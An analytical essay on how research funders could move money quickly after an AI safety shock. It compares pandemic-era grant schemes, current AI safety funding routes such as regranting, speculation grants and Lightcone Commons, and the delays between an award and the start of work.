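NIH had to keep peer review for most of its grants. *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (2021), later published in BMJ Open, examined all 1,108 COVID-19 research grants that the agency made that year. The grants took an average of 151 days from the funding announcement to the notice of award. The standard deviation was 58 days, so if the times followed a bell curve, about one grant in six took more than 209 days.

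These grants totaled $2.2 billion, or about $2 million each, ten times the normal ceiling for a RAPID grant. A slower process is easier to defend at that size. However, the study found only two grants on whether face masks work and five on airborne transmission, questions on which governments were making decisions within weeks. It measured only speed and subject matter, and did not assess whether the slower selection produced better science.

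One NIH programme, RADx-Tech, kept external review and was far faster. It began days after Congress voted extra money in April 2020, and it paid companies to develop COVID-19 tests and produce them in large numbers. Successful applicants received their money after an average of 35 days. Panels modelled on the television programme *Shark Tank*, in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors, reviewed each proposal. Many panellists came from industry, and they helped applicants fix weak or incomplete applications instead of rejecting them.

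The agency paid in phases. By January 2021, 47 projects had received first-phase money, and 30 of those had gone on to the second. IFP credits the programme with helping to double test production around the turn of the year.

RADx-Tech was quick partly because its reviewers worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay. They also reviewed a small pool of companies with a single goal, so they could compare them directly. The parts of RADx that funded broader scientific research moved more slowly. FAS, a science policy group, has recommended that Congress ask its audit office to study the outcomes of fast programmes such as RADx.

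### Why funders couldn't have everything

A 2022 study compared seven national funders in Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. It drew on documents and on interviews with staff at every funder except NSF, which the researchers could not reach. Much of the evidence is therefore the funders' own view of their performance, though the staff were fairly frank about what went wrong.

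UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, ran the largest open call of this kind, worth £172.5 million. It invited proposals on almost any aspect of COVID-19, kept peer review, and aimed to decide within two to six weeks, but some decisions took longer. The German Research Foundation (DFG) cut several steps from its review process, but its staff were still unhappy with how long the reviews took.

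Both funders were trying to combine a broad call, full peer review and a quick decision. This fails because fully reviewing so many applications takes too long. In AI safety, the Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications in 2025, and a broad call after an alarming event might attract as many. If three reviewers each spent two hours on every application, the reviews would take at least 4,800 hours. A hundred qualified reviewers who could each spare six hours a week would need at least eight weeks, and the funder would also have to find them, chase late reviews and hold a meeting.

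The funder can shorten this by narrowing the call or spending less time on each application. If it limits the call to one narrow question and receives 40 applications, the reviews take 240 hours, which six people working full-time can finish in a week. RADx-Tech worked roughly like this. If it keeps the call broad but spends eight minutes on each application, the most Fast Grants spent, 800 applications take 107 hours. If it keeps both the broad call and the full reviews, it should plan for a decision in two or three months and tell applicants so.

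Shorter forms made the problem worse. They saved applicants time, as intended, but more people applied because it was easier. UKRI received many good proposals, but also many that were poor or outside the scope of the call. DFG also thought its applications were weaker than usual and suspected that people had written them too quickly. Its five-page form didn't cover applicants' track records, so reviewers spent time looking them up, and did so inconsistently. ZonMw, the Dutch health research funder, cut the time for writing proposals from two or three months to two weeks, and some grantees later had to change their plans because of problems they hadn't foreseen.

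These reports matter for *q*, the value a project loses through hurried selection. Some of that loss comes from reviewers choosing badly, and some from applicants having too little time to think. Better reviewers can't reduce the second part, but a funder can, by asking for less detail at the start and letting successful teams revise their plans during the first few weeks.

Asking reviewers to work faster was more effective than one might expect. ZonMw received reviews in a few days instead of two or three weeks. Japan's science agency and Taiwan's science ministry also asked for faster reviews, and neither reported serious problems. But the funders that tried this thought it was unsustainable, and it would not work for very large calls for proposals.

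Funders' staff worked evenings and weekends from home to design calls, and all the funders interviewed said they could keep this up only for a short time. Those with an existing emergency scheme coped better. Japan had J-RAPID, which it had modelled on NSF's programme and used after earthquakes, and Taiwan had prepared for epidemics since the SARS outbreak. Canada had no emergency scheme but reused the forms and procedures of an ordinary programme. An AI safety funder could prepare by running a small practice call in a quiet month.

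Fast deadlines also exclude some people. NWO heard concerns that researchers with caring duties could not respond as quickly as others while schools and nurseries were closed. A first-come, first-served call over a weekend is hardest on them. Schools will probably stay open during an AI emergency, but some researchers will still be looking after children or teaching a full course when the call opens. A funder could keep back a third of the money for a second deadline two weeks later, which would only slightly delay the projects that were ready first.

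### Three instruments for the next emergency

The researchers concluded that no single scheme would meet every need in an emergency, and suggested that funders prepare three. They presented this as a starting point, because nobody had yet compared the long-term results of the different methods.

One type of funding is for work that must begin within days, such as collecting data that will soon be lost. The funder's staff choose the projects with little or no peer review, consulting experts informally if necessary. Grants are small and applications are short. The call covers a narrow topic and closes quickly, and researchers can ask beforehand whether their idea fits. Vienna's call and the Dutch data call roughly followed this model.

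Another is for urgent work that can wait a few weeks. The funder accepts a wide range of ideas but first asks for one or two pages, and staff or a standing panel quickly discard the ones that don't fit. The panel then reviews the rest, calling in outside experts only where its members lack the knowledge. Taiwan's ministry similarly filtered short pre-applications so that fewer and better ones went to full review. The extra stage takes time, but each unsuitable proposal it removes saves several hours of reviewing.

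The remaining instrument is for large awards, such as a new research centre. For these, the researchers recommend full applications and full peer review, with reviewers briefed to respond much faster than usual. A funder may invite particular teams to apply, and long forms help by discouraging casual applicants. In AI safety, this would suit a new laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, which would take months to set up anyway.

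Fast Grants does not fit neatly into any of these, since it gave up to $500,000 through a broad call with very light review. It could do this because its donors accepted that some grants would fail. Some funding mistakes in AI safety could cause harm, so funders there have more reason to avoid making large awards through their fastest process.

The table compares the methods. The NIH time runs from the announcement of the call, the Vienna time from the invitation, and the Fast Grants time from the application, so the NIH figure includes weeks that applicants spent writing.

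| Method | Award size | Days | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants: outside reviewers who need not agree | $10,000 to $500,000 | 2 promised at first, then 14 | Minutes per application; anonymous reviewers |
| NSF RAPID: staff decide | Normally up to $200,000 in 2020 | Usually under 30 | Depends on what staff know; many applications to read |
| Dutch data call: staff approve in order of arrival | Up to €50,000 | 4 until the money ran out | Shuts out anyone busy that weekend |
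| Vienna: institutions nominate, a jury chooses | Up to €50,000 | 10 | Favours senior researchers with institutional money |
| RADx-Tech: full-time expert panels | Paid in phases | 35 on average | Needs a narrow goal and weeks of donated time |
| UKRI open call: peer review | £172.5 million in total | 14 to 42 planned, not always met | Too many applications, some poor or off topic |
| NIH: peer review | About $2 million on average | 151 on average | Results come after decisions that needed them |

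## The faster routes AI safety money already takes

AI safety funders already have several ways to pay for work faster than an ordinary grant allows. They built most of these routes in calm periods, partly to reach small projects that large foundations overlook. After a shock, a funder could use these routes instead of building a new one, provided the routes can handle the amount of money.

### Regranting at Manifund

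Regranting gives selected people their own budgets for recommending grants. The FTX Future Fund used this approach before it collapsed, and the funding platform Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. According to Manifund (2025), each regrantor gets at least $100,000 and typically makes grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Most regrantors keep their jobs at places such as Google DeepMind and METR. They can recommend a grant without asking a committee, and Manifund says it can then get the money into the recipient's bank account in under a week.

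Regranting removes most of the stages of an ordinary grant. Nobody has to write a call for proposals, and a regrantor can approach a researcher who hasn't applied. But the regrantor must notice the need first, and Manifund asks regrantors for only about five hours a month. At that rate, thirteen regrantors would work a total of 65 hours a month, less than two weeks' work for one full-time grantmaker.

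Manifund reports that its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for that cycle, which ran until June 2026. The grants averaged about $14,000, and more than half were for less than $10,000. Four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the money. The programme paid for safety research, but also for a feature film and a musical about AI.

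Manifund's main evidence that regranting works is one early success. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new AI safety research group, as its first funding. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats the 2023 grant like an early stake in a start-up and estimates that its value has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

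The comparison with a start-up is weak because an investor can sell a stake, whereas a larger grant only gives a charity more money to spend. The later grant shows that Coefficient Giving expected good work from the merged organisation, but nobody knows yet whether it will do that work. Manifund also credits its regrantors with all of the growth. If another funder would have paid for Timaeus a few months later, they deserve much less credit. On Manifund's own figures, the programme breaks even only if the regrant deserves credit for at least 68% of the $7.6 million. There is some evidence that the regrantors made a difference, since Manifund thinks public comments by two of them helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

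Manifund also chose this example because it turned out well. Manifund argues, much as IFP did about pandemic research, that a few big successes can prove the value of a programme like this. But any funder that made many small grants in 2023 can probably point to a success. A fairer test would apply the same valuation to every grant Manifund made that year, and to another funder's grants.

Some smaller successes are more convincing because they don't depend on what a later funder paid. In January 2024, a $190,000 regrant funded consultants to help write about 3,600 questions that test whether AI models know how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These questions, called WMDP, became the standard benchmark for research on removing such knowledge from models. A funder would want such work after a capability surprise, and a single regrantor was able to fund it.

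### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a slow process and a fast one, and uses the slow one to check the fast one. In the slow process, evaluators called recommenders score applications and advise donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn. A round takes six to eight months, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, with recommendations due in September and payment by the end of the year.

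Speculation grants are the fast process at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, about 40 people called speculators together control roughly $20 million. Any one of them can approve a grant, sometimes within a week of the request, although SFF sets no deadline. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Applicants fill in the same full form as other SFF applicants, because SFF's recommenders will assess the project later.

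SFF deducts the speculation grant from whatever the full round recommends. An organisation that has already received $50,000 and then gets a recommendation for $200,000 receives another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the organisation gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

The round also refills speculators' budgets, so those whose grants the recommenders value more can give away more over time. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 recommends a $50,000 grant. The recommenders later judge it to be worth $33,000, measured against the best use of money in the round. Tallinn has decided to refill budgets at three times this value, so the speculator gets $99,000 on top of the remaining $150,000 and now controls $249,000.

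Unlike Fast Grants, this system includes a later review of the same projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that speculators had already paid $6.74 million to organisations that the round later recommended, and that the round endorsed $6.15 million (91%) of this. If the recommenders were right, quick decisions by individuals misplaced about 9% of the money, which is near the low end of the earlier range for *q*, the loss from hurried selection.

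The true loss may be larger. The other $0.59 million went to seven organisations whose recommended grants were smaller than the sums they had already received. One had received $235,000 but was recommended for $85,000. The figure leaves out any payments speculators made to organisations that were rejected outright in the round. The recommenders were not fully independent either. Five of the nine who made their names public are also on SFF's list of speculators, although SFF ignores a speculator's own scores when it values that person's grants.

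Many speculation grants are also less urgent than the name suggests. An organisation needs one to be sure of a place in the full round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Some of the $10,000 grants on the 2025 list probably did little more than secure that place. The largest grant on the list was $520,000.

The refill rule could discourage speculators from funding urgent work after a shock. Speculators gain by choosing projects that recommenders will still value months later, and a quick replication study may look trivial once its result is known. SFF could avoid this by promising to fully refill whatever a speculator spends on a declared emergency.

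### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026 as a platform that lets many donors share applications, evaluators and costs. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, built it on software it had helped develop for SFF. The non-profit expected donors to give about $20 million in the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million.

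Evaluators read the applications and rank the projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can follow one or more evaluators or make their own list. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one donor is giving away $10 million and would put up to $100,000 into a project, while another is giving away $5 million and would put in up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. In total, the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000.

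Splitting costs by a fixed rule saves donors time they would otherwise spend negotiating or waiting for someone else to pay first. No donor can block another's grant. Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors allocate on their advice, whatever the projects achieve, and the platform takes another 3%. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, one evaluator from the first round called the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea, though the evaluators have a financial interest in its success.

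In the first round, applications closed on 23 August, recommendations were due by 23 October, and successful applicants could expect the money within another month. A team that wanted to study the July breach of Hugging Face could have applied, but would probably have waited until November to be paid. The platform kept roughly to its schedule. By mid-November it had announced on its site, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, that donors had decided the grants.

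When a commenter complained that applicants might wait two to five months for a decision, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that later rounds would average about two months. He hopes to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks.

The platform's direct grants are more useful in an emergency. A donor gives a budget to a chosen grantor, who can approve grants alone. The donor decides how much checking each grant needs before payment. If a funded project wins money in the next round, the platform uses the first part of that award to refill the grantor's budget. For example, if a project received $10,000 early and the round awards it $60,000, the project gets another $50,000 and the grantor gets $10,000 to spend again. Lightcone Commons wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money this way within one or two weeks, but it limited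 direct grants in the first round.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants, many to individuals, for work on AI and other extreme risks. A fund manager assesses each application. Between January 2022 and April 2023, applicants waited a median of 29 days for a response, much less than at most public science agencies. The 52 grantees who asked for anonymity in that period received $1.41 million in total, an average of about $27,000 each.

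Some applicants waited much longer than the median in 2023. The fund's applications had risen from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 by early 2023. It was spending about $1 million a month, and in early July it had just under $1 million left. The managers put on hold about 40% of the grants they would otherwise have made, starting with the weakest. Not every applicant knew this, and one who had applied in late April emailed twice over the next four months and got no reply until they complained in public.

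An AI incident could bring the same combination of more applications and less money. A fund that relies on incoming donations can make grants quickly in a good year and almost stop in a bad one. In 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which also imported the fund's recent applications. An applicant who gets no answer from the fund may therefore have a second chance without writing another proposal.

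### Calls from companies and governments

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks of the closing date, so even the earliest applicants had to wait for the call to close and then up to four weeks more.

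OpenAI awarded grants, including one to Neuronpedia, which makes tools for looking inside AI models and had received its first funding, $2,500, from Manifund regrantors. But in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, whose members had run the programme, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. There seems to have been no second round. Other funders could copy the short form and the four-week promise, but they should not depend on a single team inside an AI company to sustain a programme.

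The industry's joint fund has lasted longer but moved slowly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the first round of grants began six months later, in April 2024. The fund announced more grantees in December 2025, 26 months after it started. In between, the Meridian Institute, which administered the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum had to take over. The Forum has reserved the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. That focus would suit an emergency, but the fund has not yet shown that it can spend money quickly.

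The UK-led Alignment Project, which took about 29 weeks to announce its first awards, also recruited partners abroad. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that joined in February 2026. Each receives $165,000 for a year (presumably in Canadian dollars), along with computing power and expert help, and may be extended for a second year. One project studies how to estimate the chance of very rare failures in language models, work that can probably wait for a long selection process.

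A call like this could still help in an emergency because it leaves behind proposals that experts have already read. The Alignment Project left up to 41 full proposals unfunded. Some were surely weak, but a donor could ask the UK AI Security Institute which ones narrowly missed out and, with the applicants' permission, read those first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its recommenders would have funded with more money. Such lists go out of date, and proposals written before a shock won't be about it, but the lists still identify teams that reviewers trust.

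### Micro-grants for capability jumps

A more recent proposal is aimed directly at capability surprises. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm, compared with ordinary tools such as web search. They call this harmful capability uplift:

*uplift = performance of people using the model ÷ performance of people without it*

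An uplift of 1 means the model makes no difference, and an uplift of 5 means people do five times as well with it. Their suggestions to funders include "rapid-turnaround micro-grants" for urgent investigations when leading models show unexpected jumps in capability. This suggestion is one sentence long and does not specify the grant size, the trigger or who decides.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, using data from older models, and running studies with people when the prediction crosses a set threshold. A funder could release money at the same threshold. But these predictions are least reliable when a new model behaves differently from older ones, which is often what makes a capability surprising. The funder would therefore still need someone who could release the money without relying on the prediction.

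The right size depends on how many people a study needs. Suppose 5% of people can complete a test task with ordinary tools, and researchers want to detect a fivefold uplift, to 25%. The paper recommends a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which takes about 80 people in each group, or 160 in all, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If recruiting, training and paying each person costs $500, the study costs $80,000 before salaries. Anthropic and OpenAI have published uplift studies with between 8 and 25 people per group. Even with 25, this study would miss the fivefold rise about half the time, and a company might be falsely reassured.

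A grant of $10,000 or $20,000 would therefore be too small to pay for a study that could settle the question, but it could pay a team to design the study, get ethical approval and test the task on a few volunteers while the funder considers paying for the full study. Ethical approval held up many of the drug trials that Fast Grants supported, so applying for it a few weeks earlier could be worth more than the grant.

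### Which routes could handle a shock

| Route | Who decides | Usual grant | Promised time | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | $5,000 to $50,000 | Under a week from recommendation to payment | 146 grants, $2 million in the 2025 cycle |
| SFF speculation grants | One speculator | $10,000 to $520,000 in the 2025 round | A week at best, with no deadline; payment usually within a month | Later review endorsed 91% of the money, on a generous count |
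| Lightcone Commons, rounds | Donors, usually advised by evaluators | No set size | Two months from closing, then up to a month for payment | First round decided by mid-November 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons, direct grants | One grantor | Set by the donor | One to two weeks, as a goal | Limited in the first round |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund managers | About $27,000 for anonymous grantees | None found | Median of 29 days in 2022–23; some waits of over four months |
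| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI | $100,000 to $2 million | Four weeks from closing | Paid grants; team disbanded in May 2024 |
| Alignment Project | Expert reviewers and a board | $165,000 a year for the Canadian projects | 14 to 16 weeks from launch | About 29 weeks |
| AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum | Not fixed | None found | Two rounds in 26 months |
| Proposed micro-grants | Not specified | Not specified | "Rapid" | Proposal only |

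Regranting works best with small sums. To spend $10 million at its recent average, Manifund would need to make about 730 grants, five times as many as in the whole 2025 cycle. Larger budgets would help a little, but those Manifund hoped to offer for 2026 total only $4 million, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 others. Regranting could be very useful for the first few hundred thousand dollars. A donor could choose three people who understand the event, give each $100,000 to regrant, and leave Manifund to make the payments.

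Speculators together control enough money for a larger response, but each decides alone. A $10 million programme would take the full budgets of 20 speculators with the average $500,000. They tell one another about their grants, which reduces duplication, but SFF would need a coordinator to require them to fill a gap.

Lightcone Commons would probably be the easiest to redirect. Ought, a non-profit, already sponsors a themed fund that takes applications through the platform, and applicants to the fund also enter the ordinary round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. A donor could open a similar page for a new incident and appoint direct grantors on the same day. The platform's non-profit and its company can already sign contracts with charities, individuals and businesses. But donors commit no money in advance and can leave any time before they lock in their grants,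 so a reserve would still have to supply the cash.

The calls are hard to redirect because the funder has already told applicants what the money is for. The unspent part of the AI Safety Fund is easier to redirect, but using it to respond to an AI company's incident would be awkward because AI companies help pay for the fund.

These routes suit the first step of the tiered rule, and a few regrantors or speculators could grant that $500,000 within days. For the much larger second sum, a funder would need a process more like the one Coefficient Giving used for its mathematics institute.

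## Getting from an award to work under way

After a funder approves a grant, it often takes longer to sign the contract, hire staff, and arrange computing power and model access than it took to choose the project. These steps also limit the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much new money it can turn into useful work in a given time.

### Contracts and payments

A funder supporting a university researcher usually signs the agreement with the university. The grants office wants to settle who will own the results, whether the researcher may publish freely and who is liable if something goes wrong. This can take weeks, and longer if the funder asks for something unusual, such as a limit on publishing dangerous findings. A funder can avoid most of the delay by agreeing standard terms in advance with the universities it funds most often. Each new grant then needs only a short project description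 and a budget.

The two sides may also disagree about overheads, the charge a university adds for buildings and administration. Large American research universities often charge the federal government more than 50% of a project's direct costs, while many private foundations pay 10% or 15%. A $300,000 grant leaves $200,000 for research at a 50% rate and about $273,000 at a 10% rate. An emergency fund should publish its rate before an emergency and refuse to negotiate it during one.

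American tax law requires a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, to take extra steps when it pays an organisation that isn't a public charity. The foundation must investigate the recipient, sign an agreement restricting the money to charitable purposes, collect reports on the spending and report the grant to the tax authority. If it skips these steps, it owes a tax of 20% of the grant. The rules could apply to a grant to a security company investigating an AI incident, or to a new laboratory that hasn't yet registered as a charity.

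A private foundation also needs the tax authority to approve its procedures before it gives individuals grants for study or similar purposes. It may assume approval if it hears nothing for 45 days, but that is too long to wait in an emergency. New groups often avoid these problems by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the grant, pays the team and takes legal responsibility for the spending.

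Payments abroad can take longer still. An American private foundation must either apply the same checks to a foreign organisation or obtain professional advice that the organisation is equivalent to a US public charity. Banks screen transfers for sanctions and may hold a payment while they ask questions. Some governments restrict foreign donations, and Indian organisations, for example, need official registration or permission to accept them. A funder that expects to support teams in several countries could find a partner charity in each one in advance.

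### People, computing power and models

Hiring is slow even when good candidates want the job. A researcher may owe an employer two or three months' notice, and someone from abroad may need a visa. New organisations also need founders and capable managers, and Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* argues that a shortage of them would limit any attempt to create many new groups at once.

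Recruitment can become the main problem within days, even for a small project. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The organisers decided to launch it in San Francisco about a week after learning that they had funding. Public announcements brought five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Emailing people they had picked themselves worked much better, and the programme ended up with 30 participants. Recruiting and vetting were still the hardest part, even though participants had to give up only two weeks, far less than a research post requires.

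Computing power is easier to buy, at least in small amounts. A team can rent a few advanced chips almost immediately, but cloud companies often limit how many a new customer can use, and a large cluster may require a commitment of several months.

A grant can't buy access to an unreleased model. The developer decides who may use it, and will want to settle security, confidentiality and what the researchers may publish. After an incident, the employees who handle access requests may be busy responding to it. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but researchers may need the developer's logs or a version without the usual safeguards.

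Several of these steps can overlap, so the slowest one often determines when work starts. If a contract takes six weeks, and the team then hires staff (12 weeks), arranges computing power (three weeks) and negotiates for model access (ten weeks) all at the same time, work starts 18 weeks after the award. The table compares this with other arrangements, also using invented but plausible figures.

| Arrangement | Contract | Hiring | Computing power | Model access | Weeks until work starts |
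|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New team, nothing arranged | 6 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| New team, access agreed beforehand | 6 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Existing team, more money on its current grant | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Existing team, access agreed beforehand | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Agreeing on access beforehand saves seven weeks for the existing team but no time for the new team, which is still hiring. A funder that wants quick results should therefore look first for teams that already have staff, then remove whatever else would delay them.

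### Moving researchers to a new question

Existing teams are already working on something else, so a funder has to persuade them to change direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used the NIH's targeted calls, which set aside money for topics the agency has chosen, to estimate how much it costs to do this in medicine. An algorithm compared the text of each call with scientists' earlier publications to measure how far they would have to move from their past work. Myers then estimated how this distance, the money on offer and the expected number of competitors affected their decisions to apply.

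Scientists cared far more about how close a funding call was to their existing research than about the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the main estimate from an earlier version of Myers's paper, that it took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation. Myers considered this a small change.

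Myers illustrates what "small" means with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. One natural next project is testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals. A project one standard deviation further away is testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, the monkey relative of HIV, also in these monkeys. Most outsiders would call all three the same kind of work.

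AI researchers are probably easier to redirect than biomedical scientists. Biomedical scientists may need new laboratory equipment, which often costs more than $100,000 per item, while many AI researchers can study a new question on the computers they already use. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps, so the topics were often ones that scientists had avoided. After an alarming AI incident, many researchers will already want to work on it. But the basic finding probably still applies. A specialist in image recognition might need much more persuasion to study the Hugging Face breach than a specialist in how AI agents cooperate.

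Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which might more than offset the higher cost. According to ACSH, an American science advocacy group that summarised the earlier version, the grants raised publications by 16% to 24%, but many scientists went back to their main interests when the money ended. That is a drawback for a funder trying to build a new field, but not for one that needs an answer within six months. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023), which compares European and American health funding, found that targeted programmes changed the projects that funders supported more than they changed the science those projects published.

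Researchers who do move may also produce weaker work. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals they cited in a new paper with those they had cited before. Across millions of papers and patents, work had less impact the further its authors had moved. Papers by researchers who had barely moved were roughly three times as likely to become highly cited as papers by those who had moved furthest. The penalty had grown over five decades, and it also affected researchers who turned to COVID-19.

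The penalty may be smaller than it looks. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, praises the data but lists other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thought the paper said too little about the benefits of pivoting. Citations are also a doubtful measure of emergency research, because a study that repeats a failed safety test may attract few citations and still be what a regulator urgently needs.

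For a funder, the penalty is part of *q*, the value a project loses through hurried selection. Choosing the best applicant doesn't remove the penalty if every applicant is new to the subject. A funder can reduce the penalty by paying for one or two newcomers to join a team that already knows the subject, instead of funding a group made up entirely of newcomers.

### Trials that medicine prepared in advance

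Medical researchers faced the same delays in 2020, and some had prepared for them. REMAP-CAP, a trial for intensive care patients with severe pneumonia, tests several treatments at once and can add or drop one without starting a new trial. According to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*, its designers conceived it after the 2009 influenza pandemic, and it has recruited patients since 2016. By January 2020 it was enrolling patients in 52 intensive care units in 13 countries, according to SIREN (2020), an American network for emergency medicine trials.

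The designers had also written rules for switching the trial into a pandemic mode. According to REMAP-CAP, the changes included a different main measure of success, to get results sooner, and new statistical thresholds for declaring a treatment worked. The board monitoring the data could also speak directly to public health authorities. Hanney, Straus and Holmes (2022), in *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, date the planning meeting for COVID-19 to 23 January 2020 and the first COVID-19 patient to 9 March.

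On 19 November 2020 the researchers announced that tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, helped critically ill patients. CHEST, the American association of chest physicians, reports that 28% of the 353 patients given the drug died in hospital, compared with 36% of the 402 who weren't given it. Of 48 patients given a similar drug, sarilumab, 22% died.

RECOVERY, a British trial, began much later and finished its most important test sooner. The government had called for research proposals in early February 2020. The Nuffield Department of Medicine's *Drug Trials* gives the later dates:

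- 10 March: researchers drafted the protocol
- 19 March: the first patient joined
- 14 May: the 10,000th patient joined
- 16 June: researchers reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths

The drug cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. One of the researchers said in The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work* that recruiting the first patient normally takes a year to 18 months.

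RECOVERY was fast because it was simple and enrolled patients at over 175 hospitals. According to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*, the trial recruited 13% of all COVID-19 patients in British hospitals during the first wave. Its dexamethasone comparison included more than 6,400 people, about eight times as many as the comparison that established tocilizumab's benefit. RECOVERY enrolled patients from across whole hospitals, while REMAP-CAP mostly enrolled from the much smaller number in intensive care. The two trials reported on different drugs, so their dates aren't directly comparable, but REMAP-CAP's ten-day head start clearly mattered less than RECOVERY's size.

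RECOVERY also depended on earlier preparation. Britain already paid for a network of research staff inside its hospitals. According to REF, the British exercise that assesses university research, RECOVERY's test of dexamethasone for Covid-19 used parts of a protocol the University of Nottingham had written. The protocol was probably for the trial of steroids for pandemic influenza that *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin et al., 2015) describes as "hibernated". Researchers at 40 sites had approval to begin that trial, and staff checked each year that the sites were still willing and that the drugs and paperwork were still usable. They aimed to recruit the first patient within four weeks of a pandemic.

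Others were less well prepared. Hanney and colleagues describe waste on an unprecedented scale, with many studies that were too small, badly designed, unfinished or duplicates of one another. Britain's speed also disrupted other research. *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* reports that the health department told research staff on 16 March 2020 to give priority to national COVID-19 studies, and that the research network then stopped setting up hospital sites for other studies.

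### Instruments for AI research

An AI safety funder could prepare teams in much the same way as the Nottingham trial. A standby contract pays a team a small yearly fee to stay ready and settles in advance what it will do, how soon it will start and what it will charge. Suppose a funder pays ten teams $50,000 a year each, or $500,000 in total. As in the earlier example, each week saved on a $5 million project is worth $50,000. If there are two shocks in a year and the contracts save eight weeks on one such project each time, they are worth $800,000. With one shock they are worth $400,000, which is $100,000 less than they cost. They would be much better value if each shock needed several of the teams. The contracts should also name the people who will do the work, because a team that has lost its specialist is no longer ready to start.

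A supplement adds money to a grant that a team already has. It is probably the easiest kind of funding to arrange, since the university has already accepted the terms and the staff are already at work. A short amendment can state the new task, the extra sum and the end date. Supplements favour existing grantees, though, so a funder should also have standby contracts with some teams it doesn't normally fund.

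Letting a team redirect an existing grant can be even faster, because the team already has the money. Ordinary grants often require approval for this. Good Science Project quotes NIH rules that require it for changes such as replacing one animal species with another or moving the emphasis to a different disease. A funder could write a standing exception into every AI safety grant, letting teams spend up to a quarter of their remaining money on a declared emergency after sending a one-page notice. If the funder then extends the original grant by the number of months spent on the emergency, researchers needn't fear losing their jobs for helping. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* proposes something similar for ordinary science, with up to six months of bridge funding for laboratories whose grants have ended.

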